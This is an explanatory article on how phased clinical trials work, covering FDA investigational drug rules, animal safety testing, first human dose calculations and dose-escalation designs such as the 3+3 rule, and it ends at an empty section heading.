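# Phased clinical trials: how evidence is gathered before a drug is approved, and whether AI models can be tested the same way

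## What phased trials are for and how the law arranges them

In a phased clinical trial programme, researchers give a new drug first to a few dozen people, then to hundreds, then often to thousands, and use what they learn from each group to decide whether and how to treat the next. Drug companies around the world work this way, largely because regulators expect it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell, recognizes three phases of human testing before a drug goes on sale. It numbers them 1 to 3, though many doctors write I to III. Studies of a drug already on sale are called Phase 4.

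Drugs are tested in stages because nobody knows at the outset whether a new drug is safe in people or whether it works, and finding out requires giving it to them. The first participants take the drug when the least is known about its risks. If it damages the liver at ordinary doses, it is better to learn this from 30 closely watched volunteers than from 3,000 patients at home. But a trial of 30 volunteers can detect only common effects that appear fairly quickly, and it provides almost no evidence about whether a drug prevents strokes. Researchers therefore enroll more people as the evidence grows, and each larger group lets them answer questions that the smaller one could not.

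At every step, somebody has to make a benefit-risk judgment, deciding whether a drug's likely benefits are worth the harm it may cause in a given group of patients. Severe nausea may be tolerable in a drug for lymphoma but unacceptable in one for hay fever.

### Permission to begin

A company with a compound that lowers blood pressure in rats might want to test it in people. The company would legally be the trial's sponsor, the party that initiates the trial and takes responsibility for it. A university, a government agency or a single doctor can also be a sponsor. The sponsor usually leaves the treatment of participants to investigators, who are mostly doctors at hospitals and research clinics.

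The federal drug statute, as printed in govinfo's *Food and Drugs*, bars anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines for sale or use without an approved application, which must contain full reports of studies on whether the drug is safe and effective. Under these rules alone, a company could not ship a drug for the trials it needs to get approval. Congress therefore provided for an exemption for drugs that qualified experts are using solely for research. A company claims it by filing an investigational new drug application, or IND, which also has an older, more descriptive name, "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug".

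An exemption permits only limited use of the drug. *Investigational New Drug Application* (2026) sets out the current rules in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations. The company may send the drug only to investigators in the trial and may not advertise it as safe or effective. It may charge participants only with the FDA's written authorization, and in a trial it may charge only the direct cost of supplying the drug. It also may not prolong a study once the results seem sufficient for a marketing application. Without these limits, a company could sell an unapproved drug indefinitely by presenting the sales as research.

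The IND describes the compound's chemistry and manufacture, any earlier use in people, and the plan for the coming year, with an estimate of how many patients will take the drug. It includes a protocol, the detailed written plan, for each study. It also contains the laboratory and animal results, which help researchers choose a starting dose. The company must name the people who evaluated those results and concluded that the trial would be reasonably safe. The amount of animal testing needed depends on the trial. For example, giving volunteers a few doses requires less than giving people daily tablets for months.

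The company may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the IND unless the agency objects, or sooner if the agency clears it. This does not mean the FDA has approved the drug, and the trial itself does not need formal approval.

The FDA objects to a trial by issuing a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends a running one. When a running trial is put on hold, investigators must stop enrolling people and should take current participants off the drug, unless the FDA lets those participants stay on it for their own safety. For a Phase I trial, the main grounds for a hold are an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators, a misleading or incomplete briefing document for those investigators, or too little information to assess the risk. Weak scientific design becomes a ground only from Phase II onward, when the FDA may stop a trial whose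 plan clearly cannot meet its stated aims.

Once a trial is on hold, the FDA's silence no longer lets it go ahead. The agency has 30 days to answer a sponsor's complete response to its objections, but if it misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped. The FDA explained this general approach in the preamble to its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987). One commenter had proposed that the agency impose a hold only after the sponsor had exhausted every appeal, except where participants' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA replied that hold procedures had to suit a system in which reviewers have little time to decide whether a study may start or continue. That seems right, because a regulator that lets trials begin by default needs a quick way to stop them.

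The company also needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), an ethics committee that protects the rights and welfare of participants. The board must explicitly approve each study before it starts and keep reviewing it while it runs. The FDA reviews evidence about the drug across all the trials under an IND, whereas the board judges whether a single study's risks are reasonable and its consent form is honest.

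Investigators must then tell participants that the drug is experimental and obtain their informed consent, including from those who receive a comparison treatment. The law allows narrow exceptions, such as emergency research on unconscious patients. To run such a trial without consent, a sponsor must file a separate IND and wait for written authorization from the FDA, however long that takes.

In the European Union, by contrast, a sponsor applies for each trial through a shared portal, and each country where the trial will run decides whether to authorize it. Ethics review is part of that decision. For most new medicines, the European Medicines Agency later evaluates the evidence and the European Commission grants the licence to sell.

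### The three phases

The legal definitions are short. The table below condenses them from eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* (2026).

| Phase | Usual number of people | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 80 healthy volunteers or patients | Learn how the body processes the drug, what the drug does in the body and which side effects appear as the dose rises; gain early signs of benefit if possible |
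| II | No more than several hundred patients with the disease | Test in controlled studies whether the drug works for a particular use; find common short-term side effects |
| III | Several hundred to several thousand | Gather the further evidence needed to weigh benefit against risk and to write instructions for doctors |

In Phase I, 40 healthy volunteers might take gradually larger doses of the blood pressure drug under observation. The results have to be good enough for researchers to design a sound Phase II trial, with perhaps 250 patients who have high blood pressure. Some of these patients would be in a control arm, which receives a placebo or an existing treatment so that researchers can see what happens without the new drug. Researchers normally assign patients to groups at random. Phase III might then enrol 3,000 patients, including older people and people with other illnesses,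 for a year or more.

The numbers describe common practice and are not quotas, so a Phase I programme with 120 participants breaks no rule. The phases may also overlap. For example, a company can start treating patients in Phase II while it is still running a late Phase I study in volunteers to test how the drug interacts with food.

Ordinarily the sponsor, not the FDA, decides whether the evidence justifies moving to the next phase. One IND can cover several phases. To add a new study, the sponsor sends the protocol to the FDA and obtains the ethics board's approval, in either order, with no new 30-day wait. The FDA can still impose a hold at any time, and a sponsor that wants to raise the dose beyond the protocol or enrol significantly more people must first submit the change and get the board's approval.

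The company and the FDA have their most important discussion at the end of Phase II, before the company commits large sums to Phase III. The company can request a meeting at which FDA staff consider whether it is safe to proceed and whether the planned trials could support approval. According to eCFR, if the company runs the trials as agreed, the FDA presumes that their aims and design are sufficient for approval unless a significant scientific development intervenes, though the results may still be bad.

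Throughout the programme, investigators and sponsors watch for serious adverse events, which are harmful events during treatment that cause death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors may also count other important events that need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. An event counts whether or not the drug caused it, so a participant who breaks a hip on an icy pavement and goes to hospital has had a serious adverse event.

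A sponsor must send the FDA an urgent report of a reaction during a trial only if the reaction is serious and unexpected and some evidence links it to the drug. The sponsor has at most 15 days to report it, or 7 days if it is fatal or life-threatening. A single case of severe liver injury can be enough evidence, because the condition is rare and drugs are a known cause. A single heart attack in a trial of older patients with high blood pressure usually is not, since some of them would have had heart attacks anyway. Heart attacks would point to the drug only if they were more common among people taking it than among comparable people who were not. This is one reason a control arm matters for safety as well as for measuring benefit.

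### Approval and after

If Phase III goes well, the company submits a marketing application with the full results. The FDA needs a reason to object to stop a first trial, but at this stage the company must show that the drug is safe under the proposed conditions of use and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The statute, as reproduced by govinfo, defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The FDA may accept one such trial with confirmatory evidence if it judges that the science supports doing so. It must refuse an application that doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the drug is safe.

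This shift makes sense because a mistaken approval can expose millions of patients who reasonably assume that somebody has checked the drug, while a mistaken decision to allow a Phase I trial exposes a few dozen volunteers who know the drug is experimental.

Phase IV covers studies and safety monitoring after approval, which can detect harms too rare or too slow to appear in earlier trials. If new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe, or that substantial evidence of its benefit is lacking, the government must withdraw approval after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. If a drug poses an imminent danger to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

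### Where the phases came from

The American system took its modern form after the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The FDA had not approved thalidomide, but the company hoping to sell it in the United States had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug, which the rules hardly restricted. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. It also stopped marketing applications from taking effect automatically if the FDA did not act in time. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, later said in an article by Bren for the agency's website that most people at the time did not know how to run the controlled trials the new law required.

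The FDA's investigational drug rules of 1963 set out the sequence of three phases, but cancer researchers had already been building something similar. Band's *The Years of Creativity* describes how a national chemotherapy programme passed promising compounds from screening to groups of cooperating hospitals. The hospitals pooled their patients to get answers faster and agreed on common standards for choosing patients and measuring the effect of treatment.

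The current definitions of the phases date from a rewrite that the FDA proposed in 1983 and completed in 1987. The 1983 draft, *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, gives the same participant numbers as the current rules but a different condition for starting Phase III. In the draft, Phase III was to follow once preliminary evidence of effectiveness "has been established", while the final version requires only preliminary evidence "suggesting" effectiveness. A sponsor may therefore enter the largest and most expensive phase with considerable doubt about whether the drug works.

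In the rewrite, FDA also decided to focus its review on participants' safety in Phase I and to examine scientific quality as well in Phases II and III, when the results would have to support a marketing decision. It wanted to give researchers more freedom in early studies, including to adjust a Phase I protocol as they learned, as long as the change did not significantly affect safety.

Nearly forty years later, the FDA thinks early trials have become too slow again. In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), FDA official Karim Mikhail wrote that Phase I trials can take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China. Mikhail blamed unclear requirements, which lead companies to submit more data than necessary for fear of a hold. Mikhail also blamed later delays in ethics review and hospital contracts. If Mikhail is right, the 30-day wait is a small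 part of the problem. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) includes an estimate that companies could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only the manufacturing data that a first human trial requires.

In September 2026 the agency also opened a pilot programme. According to FDA (2026), outside research institutions work with companies in the pilot and advise them on the animal studies, manufacturing data and trial plans in their applications. The FDA reviews each part as it arrives instead of waiting for a complete file, though the announcement still mentions the 30-day period and a possible hold. The agency hopes to find problems earlier, while companies can still fix them without stopping a trial.

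## Animal and laboratory tests before the first human dose

Before anyone takes the new blood pressure drug, its developers have to choose a first dose that will probably do no harm and work out which organs to monitor in case it does. They rely on nonclinical tests, which use animals, cells or computer models instead of people. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan have agreed on a common set of these tests, so companies rarely have to repeat studies for each market. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* (2009), which is still current, describes the set. ICH is an international forum where regulators and drug companies set technical standards.

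### What the tests cover

The largest of these tests are repeated-dose toxicity studies. Researchers give the drug, usually every day, to two species of mammal, at least one of which is not a rodent. Rats and dogs are a common pair. Some groups get a low dose, others a much higher one, and a control group gets none. The researchers track the animals' weight, blood and behaviour, and at the end they examine the organs under a microscope. They use two species because a drug that rats break down quickly may build up in dogs, and nobody yet knows which species humans will resemble.

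The highest dose given to animals should normally cause some harm, because researchers want to learn which organs are damaged first and whether they recover. But raising the dose eventually stops providing useful information. A company can usually stop at 1,000 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, or at a dose that gives the animals 50 times the exposure expected in patients (exposure is the amount of drug in the blood over time).

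A two-week study in each species is generally enough for a human trial of up to two weeks. For a longer trial, the animal studies must last at least as long as the trial, up to six months in rodents and nine months in the other species (the EU accepts six). The company can therefore start Phase I after fairly short studies, as long as it finishes the long ones before it treats patients for a year in Phase III.

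Researchers also compare how human and animal tissues break down the drug. Sometimes people produce a breakdown product that the test animals hardly made, so the animal studies provide little evidence about its safety. If it accounts for more than 10% of all drug-related exposure in people, and people have much more of it than any test animal had, the company should normally test it separately before Phase III.

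Researchers also check how the drug affects the heart and circulation, breathing and the nervous system. A drug can stop an animal's breathing without leaving any mark on its lungs, so examining tissue under a microscope isn't enough. For the heart, laboratories test whether the drug blocks hERG, a channel that helps heart muscle reset between beats, because blocking it can occasionally trigger a fatal heart rhythm. The FDA's *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* lists heart cells grown from human stem cells as a possible addition to this test.

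Damage to genes can lead to cancer years later. A test for gene mutations, usually in bacteria, is enough for a trial in which each person takes a single dose. Before people take repeated doses, researchers add a test for broken or missing chromosomes in mammalian cells or living animals.

The main toxicity studies must follow good laboratory practice, a set of rules on how laboratories run and document their work. Early studies of how a drug works generally don't follow these rules. *FDA Requests Comments on Lab Study Info Collection Process* (2026) explains that laboratories in the United States must keep records and write a final report on each study, covering matters such as quality inspections and the make-up of the substance tested. The rules let an inspector trace a result back to a particular animal, but they don't ensure that the experiment was well chosen.

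### What can wait

| Tests | When companies usually need them |
|---|---|
| Heart, breathing and nervous system | Before the first human dose |
| Repeated-dose toxicity in two species | Before the first human dose, with longer studies before longer trials |
| Damage to genes | One test before a single dose, a second before repeated doses, the full set before Phase II |
| Fertility | Before large or long trials, such as Phase III |
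| Harm to the embryo or fetus | Before Phase III in the United States if participants use contraception; often earlier in the EU and Japan |
| Development of offspring before and after birth | With the marketing application |
| Cancer | With the marketing application, or after approval for some serious diseases |

Companies abandon many drugs early, so running every animal study at the start would waste many animals. Some studies can also wait for more specific reasons. For example, men can join Phase I before a male fertility study in animals because researchers have already examined the testes of animals in the repeated-dose studies. The European Medicines Agency considers that examination as sensitive as a fertility study for detecting damage to the reproductive organs.

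The rules on pregnancy show how regulators reason about the remaining risk. Up to 150 women who could become pregnant may take the drug for up to three months before the full embryo studies, provided that preliminary studies in two species are available and the women take precautions against pregnancy. In Phase III trials with such precautions, fewer than 0.1% of women became pregnant per menstrual cycle. At that rate, 150 women taking the drug for three months would have fewer than 150 × 3 × 0.001 = 0.45 expected pregnancies in total.

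Companies can do fewer tests if they give people very little of the drug. In one kind of microdose trial, each participant receives at most 100 micrograms in total. That amount must also be no more than a hundredth of either the dose expected to have an effect or the highest dose that didn't harm animals. Companies need a toxicity study in only one species before this kind of trial, which can show researchers where the drug goes in the body but not whether people tolerate a useful dose.

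Regulators may also let a company shorten, postpone or omit some studies if the drug is for advanced cancer or another life-threatening disease without effective treatments, because a patient who is likely to die soon has less to lose from an unknown long-term risk.

### Calculating the first dose

The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) describes a method companies can use to calculate the highest safe first dose for healthy volunteers. The guidance isn't legally binding, and a company may start with a lower dose.

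The calculation of the first human dose begins with the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose tested in a species that caused no significant increase in harmful effects compared with the control group. An effect generally counts as harmful if it would be unacceptable in a volunteer after the first dose. Researchers should take an unusual heart lesion in two of eight dogs seriously, even if the numbers are too small for statistical significance.

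A NOAEL depends partly on which doses the researchers chose. If they gave dogs 10, 30 and 100 mg/kg and saw harm at 30 and 100, the NOAEL is 10, though 25 might also have been harmless. They could also have missed an uncommon harm at 10, because the groups are small.

Suppose the NOAEL of the blood pressure drug is 50 mg/kg in rats and 10 mg/kg in dogs. Small animals usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than large ones, so doses match better across species when researchers calculate them per square metre of body surface. A rat weighs about 6 kg for each square metre of surface, and a 60 kg adult weighs about 37 kg for each. The rats' 50 mg/kg is therefore 300 mg per square metre, and dividing by 37 gives 8.1 mg/kg for a person.

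The FDA combines these steps into one divisor for each species, 6.2 for rats and 1.8 for dogs:

- Rat: 50 ÷ 6.2 = 8.1 mg/kg in human terms
- Dog: 10 ÷ 1.8 = 5.56 mg/kg in human terms
- Lower of the two, divided by a safety factor of 10: 0.556 mg/kg
- For a 60 kg person: 0.556 × 60 = 33 mg

Researchers use the lowest figure unless they have reason to think another species is a better guide. For one class of drugs that act on genetic messages, they normally rely on monkeys because monkeys, unlike rodents, have the same main side effect as people. In another case, the rat seemed the most relevant species, but researchers used the figure from dogs because the dogs had developed heart damage that doctors could not have monitored in people.

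The safety factor allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and for harms that animals can't report, such as headaches. The usual factor is 10, which is based on custom rather than data. The FDA advises a larger factor if the harm in animals was irreversible, came without warning or rose steeply with dose, or if nobody has tried a drug with the same target in people. With a factor of 30, the first dose would fall to 11 mg. A factor below 10 may be reasonable for a drug from a familiar class whose side effects are mild, predictable and easy to monitor.

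The conversion by surface area is itself a cautious choice. It assumes that tolerable doses rise with body weight to the power of 0.67. For cancer drugs, later analyses found that 0.75 fitted the highest tolerable doses better, which would lead to higher starting doses. The FDA kept 0.67, partly because it was safer and partly because no data showed which power was best for NOAELs. In the example, the agency's average factor for dogs at 0.75 would raise the first dose only from 33 mg to 37 mg. If the limit had come from rats, the dose would have risen by about half.

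### Starting from the smallest active dose

A NOAEL is useful only if the drug can harm the animals in the way it might harm people. This is doubtful for many antibodies, which may bind tightly to a human protein but only loosely, or not at all, to the monkey version. After one antibody, TGN1412, badly injured six volunteers in 2006, European regulators promoted a different starting point for high-risk drugs, the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), which is the smallest dose that researchers expect to have any biological effect in people.

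Researchers estimate the lowest dose likely to have a biological effect in people mainly from experiments on human cells, combined with animal data and a model of how much drug will reach the blood. For an antibody, they often calculate what share of its target molecules it will occupy. In the simplest model, that share is C ÷ (C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the targets.

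Suppose K is 1 nanomole per litre and human cells begin to respond when the drug occupies 10% of the targets. Solving the equation gives a concentration of 0.11 nanomoles per litre, or about 0.017 mg per litre for an antibody of typical size. An adult has roughly 3 litres of blood plasma, so the first dose would be about 0.05 mg.

Suppose monkeys had tolerated 10 mg/kg of the same antibody. For large proteins given into the bloodstream, the FDA advises converting doses by body weight alone, so the human equivalent is also 10 mg/kg. Dividing by 10 and multiplying by 60 kg gives a first dose of 60 mg, which is 1,200 times the MABEL dose. In such a case, researchers should normally start with the lower dose.

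MABEL is preferable when a drug works in a new way, when it stimulates the immune system, or when no animal has a closely similar target. Its main disadvantage is that researchers may have to raise the dose many more times to reach a useful level. This matters little for healthy volunteers, but a patient with advanced cancer may spend weeks on a dose too small to help. The estimate can also be wrong, because cells in a dish lack most of the body's ways of amplifying a response.

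The NOAEL method is usually adequate for ordinary tablets, but comparing the result with the active dose is still worthwhile, as the FDA suggests. Some drugs harm people by doing too much of what they are meant to do. If 10 mg of the new drug is enough to lower blood pressure, 33 mg might make a healthy volunteer faint, even if researchers saw nothing they considered harmful in dogs.

### How well animals predict harm in people

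The best-known estimate of how well animal tests predict human toxicity comes from Olson and colleagues (2000), in *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals*. They collected data from 12 drug companies on 150 compounds that had caused toxicity in people. For 71% of the human toxicities, at least one animal species had shown something similar. Non-rodents alone predicted 63% and rodents alone 43%, which is a reasonable argument for testing both. Of the toxicities that animals predicted, 94% first appeared in studies of a month or less, so short studies before Phase I seem to detect most of what animals can reveal.

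Olson and colleagues started with drugs that had harmed people and looked back at the animal results, so their 71% figure can't be read as the chance that a drug with clean animal results is safe. To estimate that chance, they would have had to start with drugs that had clean animal results and count how many later harmed people. That requires including drugs that were harmless to people, and their sample had none.

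The share of drugs that are harmful to people can greatly change how often a clean animal result is right. If 200 of 1,000 drugs are harmful and animal tests detect 71% of them, the tests miss 58. If the tests also give clean results for 80% of the 800 harmless drugs, that makes 640 correct clean results, and a clean result is right 92% of the time. If 600 of the 1,000 drugs were harmful instead, the same tests would miss 174 and correctly clear 320, and a clean result would be right only 65% of the time.

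In *An Analysis of the Use of Dogs in Predicting Human Toxicology and Drug Safety*, Bailey, Thew and Balls (2013) examined 2,366 drugs with both animal and human data. They calculated likelihood ratios, which measure how much a test result should change one's estimate of the risk. Harm in dogs was often strong evidence that a drug would harm people, though the strength of that evidence varied more than a hundredfold between kinds of drug and effect. The absence of harm in dogs provided almost no evidence that people would be unharmed.

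Monticello and colleagues (2017), researchers from a consortium of drug companies, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Current Nonclinical Testing Paradigm Enables Safe Entry to First-in-Human Clinical Trials*. They compared animal results with early human trials for 182 compounds. When animals showed no toxicity in an organ, people also showed none in 86% of cases. When animals did show toxicity, it appeared in people only 43% of the time.

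If four in five comparisons show no harm in early trials anyway, someone who predicted safety every time would be right 80% of the time without testing any animals, so 86% is only a modest improvement. The two studies also differ because Bailey and colleagues used side effects that doctors had recorded for drugs in general, including rare ones, while Monticello and colleagues looked at early trials, where a few people take cautious doses. Clean animal results may therefore be fairly good evidence that a first small dose is safe, but poor evidence that a drug is safe for general use.

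All of this research is also limited because developers usually abandon a drug that badly injures animals, so nobody finds out whether it would have injured people. Some of those drugs might have been useful medicines.

### Replacing animal tests

The FDA now argues that companies rely on animals too much. In *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies*, the agency cites TGN1412, which monkeys had tolerated at up to 500 times the planned human dose. It also cites research reporting that mouse genes respond very differently from human genes during inflammation. That finding is less settled than the FDA implies. Seok and colleagues reported the mismatch in 2013, but in 2015 Takao and Miyakawa reanalysed the same data, using only genes that had changed in both species, and found a close match. Their choice of genes favoured agreement, so neither paper settles how useful mice are.

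The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which Congress passed in December 2022, changed the statute to refer to "nonclinical tests" rather than animal tests. The act still allows animal studies, but a company may now support its first human trial with cell experiments, computer models or organ chips, which are small devices that keep living human cells in conditions resembling an organ.

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out its animal-testing requirement, beginning with monoclonal antibodies, which are drugs made from copies of a single antibody. It promised to promote computer models and lab-grown human tissue, and said that companies with strong non-animal data might get a faster review. BioPharma Dive reported that the agency would at first ask companies to submit such data alongside animal results, so its reviewers could gain experience with both. This could mean more work for companies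 in the short run.

Antibodies are a sensible place to start reducing animal tests, because animals are often poor models for them and the tests are expensive. According to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), a typical antibody programme uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, or as much as $7.2 million for the animals alone. *FDA Eases Animal Tests for Life-Saving Antibody Drugs* (2025) describes a December 2025 FDA proposal that would let companies shorten or skip general toxicity studies for some antibodies that bind a single target. In 2026 the FDA also published a draft on reducing animal studies for certain cancer drugs. Drug companies, regulatory specialists and laboratory-animal groups responded by asking for flexibility over when to rely on animals, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug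 regulation.

On September 21, 2026, the FDA issued a rule to replace "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its own regulations. The FDA (2026) said that the rule would not prohibit animal studies or change the standard of evidence, and published 25 examples of non-animal methods in use. According to Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026), the public can comment until December 7, and the FDA will withdraw the rule if it receives significant objections. Otherwise, the rule could take effect as early as February 4, 2027. Both chambers of Congress have passed versions of the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, which would require the change, but they have not yet agreed on one text.

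In March 2026 the FDA published draft principles for validating non-animal tests. The draft says a developer should define exactly what regulatory question a method is meant to answer and show that the method is relevant to human biology. It does not assess particular methods (Federal Register, 2026).

One of the better-known studies tested 27 drugs on a liver chip made by the company Emulate. According to Nexithon Technologies, the chip identified 87% of the drugs that damage the human liver and raised no false alarms about the harmless ones, though the FDA had not yet formally qualified it. Unlike Olson's sample, this one included harmless drugs, so researchers could measure false alarms. But the sample was so small that even if 13 of the drugs were harmless, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. The result also doesn't apply to the heart or the brain.

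Rise for Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments, objects that new methods must pass a test that animal studies never had to pass. The complaint is fair, because the FDA itself has described some animal models as unvalidated, and the evidence that a clean result in animals predicts safety in people is so weak that nobody would accept it from a new device. That doesn't mean companies should stop using animals before they have something better. A liver chip can only detect harm to the liver, whereas a study in dogs can reveal damage to an organ that nobody had thought to test. The case for replacing animal studies is strongest where researchers have a narrow question and can check the new method against drugs whose effects in people they already know.

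Reducing animal testing will also depend on regulators in other countries. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that experts writing a year after the FDA's plan saw early benefits but named international agreement as a remaining problem. A company that wants to sell its blood pressure drug worldwide has little reason to give up its rat and dog studies while regulators elsewhere still expect them.

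## First trials in humans and how doses are raised

For the blood pressure drug, the animal results set a maximum first dose of 33 mg, and other experiments suggested that 10 mg might be enough to work. Neither figure comes from tests in people, so researchers start the first human trial with a low dose. They then give small groups of volunteers successively larger doses, examining each group's results before they treat the next.

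### Rising doses, one group at a time

Most programmes begin with single doses. The sponsor might plan five groups of eight healthy volunteers and assign each group one dose, rising from 5 mg to 10, 20, 40 and 60 mg. In each group six people take the drug once, two take a placebo, and all eight stay in a clinic for a few days. The 33 mg limit covers only the first dose, so later groups can exceed it if the earlier ones tolerate theirs. Doctors monitor blood pressure, heart rhythm and symptoms, and a laboratory measures how much of the drug is in the blood. The investigators and the sponsor then decide whether to raise the dose as planned, raise it by less, repeat it or stop.

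Researchers often double or triple the dose while it is far below the level they expect to have an effect, and take smaller steps after that. Sims pointed out in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* that even a very cautious first dose only postpones the risk, because the rising doses must eventually reach the range where the drug acts on the body. For some drugs, the response climbs steeply within that range. Sims suggested splitting a dose over three days, for example 10% on the first, 30% on the second and 60% on the third, so that doctors could stop after giving a tenth of it.

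Researchers next test repeated doses, with each group taking the drug daily for a week or two. A drug can build up when doses are repeated. If half of each dose is still in the body when the next one is due, the amount levels off at twice what it was after a single dose (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If 80% remains, it levels off at five times. Researchers therefore usually start repeated dosing well below the highest single dose that volunteers have tolerated.

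Researchers often give the drug to one person in a group, and sometimes placebo to another, at least a day before treating the others. This practice, called sentinel dosing, mainly protects against reactions that nearly everyone would have. If six people are due to receive the drug and it would injure all of them, sentinel dosing reduces the number of injuries from six to one. If the drug would injure one person in ten, the expected number of injuries falls only from 0.60 to 0.55, because the first person will probably be fine and the other five will then receive it.

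It also works only if the wait is long enough. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) recommends that every protocol justify the interval between participants and state how long the laboratory will take to return safety results. A one-day wait is of little use if the crucial blood test takes two days to come back. No practical wait would reveal a harm that takes months to appear. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that 43 patients took for two or four weeks without obvious liver damage. In the next trial, a patient's liver began to fail in week 13. The investigators stopped treatment for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage and five people died.

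The protocol also contains stopping rules, which commit the investigators to halting if specified events occur. For the blood pressure drug, they might stop raising the dose if two volunteers faint or if the concentration in anyone's blood exceeds a level that harmed dogs. Without such a rule, people who have spent years on a drug would have to decide during the trial whether two fainting fits were a coincidence.

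### Healthy volunteers or patients

Healthy volunteers are easier to recruit than patients, and they take few other medicines that could confuse the results. Their bodies can also cope better if something goes wrong. But they get no medical benefit, so the risk to them has to be very low. Researchers generally test toxic cancer drugs in patients from the start, since it would be hard to justify giving a healthy person a drug that damages bone marrow.

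The choice is harder for drugs that act on the immune system. A patient's disease and other medicines may hide a reaction or make it worse. The Royal Statistical Society's working party proposed that the sponsor and the regulator each classify a drug's planned doses as low, medium or high risk before the trial, and that healthy people not take part in high-risk trials. It counted any drug that was the first of its class as high risk. This strict standard would keep healthy volunteers out of the first trials of many ordinary tablets.

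### The 3+3 rule for cancer drugs

In cancer trials, researchers have traditionally looked for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. They define a dose-limiting toxicity in advance, as a side effect severe enough to stop the dose being raised, such as a dangerous fall in white blood cells during the first three or four weeks of treatment. The most familiar procedure is the 3+3 rule:

1. Treat three patients at the lowest dose.
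2. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, treat three new patients at the next dose.
3. If one has, treat three more at the same dose, and move up only if none of those three has one.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have one, stop. The next dose down becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

Suppose a share *p* of patients would have a dose-limiting toxicity at some dose. Under the rule, the trial moves past that dose if none of the first three patients has one, which has probability (1 − *p*)³, or if exactly one does and none of the next three does, which has probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³. For *p* = 30%, these probabilities are 34.3% and 15.1%, so the trial has about a 49% chance of moving past the dose.

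The table applies this to a trial with five doses. The last column gives the chance that the trial ends with each dose as its maximum.

| Patients who would have a dose-limiting toxicity | Chance of moving past the dose | Chance of choosing it as the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 26% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |
| 30% | 49% | 26% |
| 50% | 17% | 5% |

In the remaining 3% of trials, even the lowest dose fails. If doctors wanted the dose that is too toxic for 30% of patients, the rule would find it only about a quarter of the time, and in roughly seven trials out of ten it would lead to a lower dose or none. Yet when a dose really is too toxic for half of patients, a trial that reaches it still has a 17% chance of going higher. (Many trials treat extra patients at the chosen dose as a check, which the table leaves out.)

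The rule performs poorly because it uses little information. Investigators base each decision on three or six patients and ignore what they saw at other doses. One toxicity in six patients is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to 64%. The rule remains in use because any doctor can apply it without a computer, and because its errors mostly lead to doses that are too low rather than too high, although too low a dose can also harm patients with advanced cancer.

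### Designs that use a model

In 1990 O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method. Investigators choose a target, such as a 25% rate of dose-limiting toxicity, and a statistician models how toxicity rises with dose. After each group of patients, the statistician updates the model with all the results so far, and the next group receives the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to the target.

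In a much simplified version, suppose researchers consider three possibilities equally likely. The drug may be mild, with toxicity rates of 10% at dose 3 and 15% at dose 4. It may be moderate, with 20% and 30%, or harsh, with 35% and 50%. Averaging these gives an estimate of 32% for dose 4. The researchers then treat three patients at dose 3. If none has a toxicity, the mild possibility becomes more likely, the estimate for dose 4 falls to 26%, and the next patients receive dose 4. If one has a toxicity, the estimate for dose 4 rises to 35% while dose 3 stands at 24%, so the next patients stay on dose 3. In both cases, results at dose 3 change the estimate for dose 4, which cannot happen under the 3+3 rule.

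Hospitals were slow to adopt the method because it needs a statistician and software throughout the trial, and doctors may distrust a dose they can't work out for themselves. In 2015 Liu and Yuan published a simpler alternative, the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN. Statisticians do the calculations beforehand and give the investigators two cut-offs. For a target toxicity rate of 30%, with the usual settings, investigators raise the dose if at most 23.6% of patients at the current dose have had a dose-limiting toxicity, lower it if at least 35.9% have, and otherwise keep it the same. If two of six patients (33%) have had one, they would treat more people at the same dose, whereas under the 3+3 rule they would abandon it.

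In computer simulations, both designs generally find the target dose more often than 3+3 and treat more patients near it. They are better mainly because investigators can set the target themselves and keep adding patients at a promising dose. With 25 or 30 patients, any design will still often pick the wrong dose. The dose can also rise too fast under a badly chosen model, so protocols normally forbid skipping untested doses.

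### Why the highest tolerable dose may be too high

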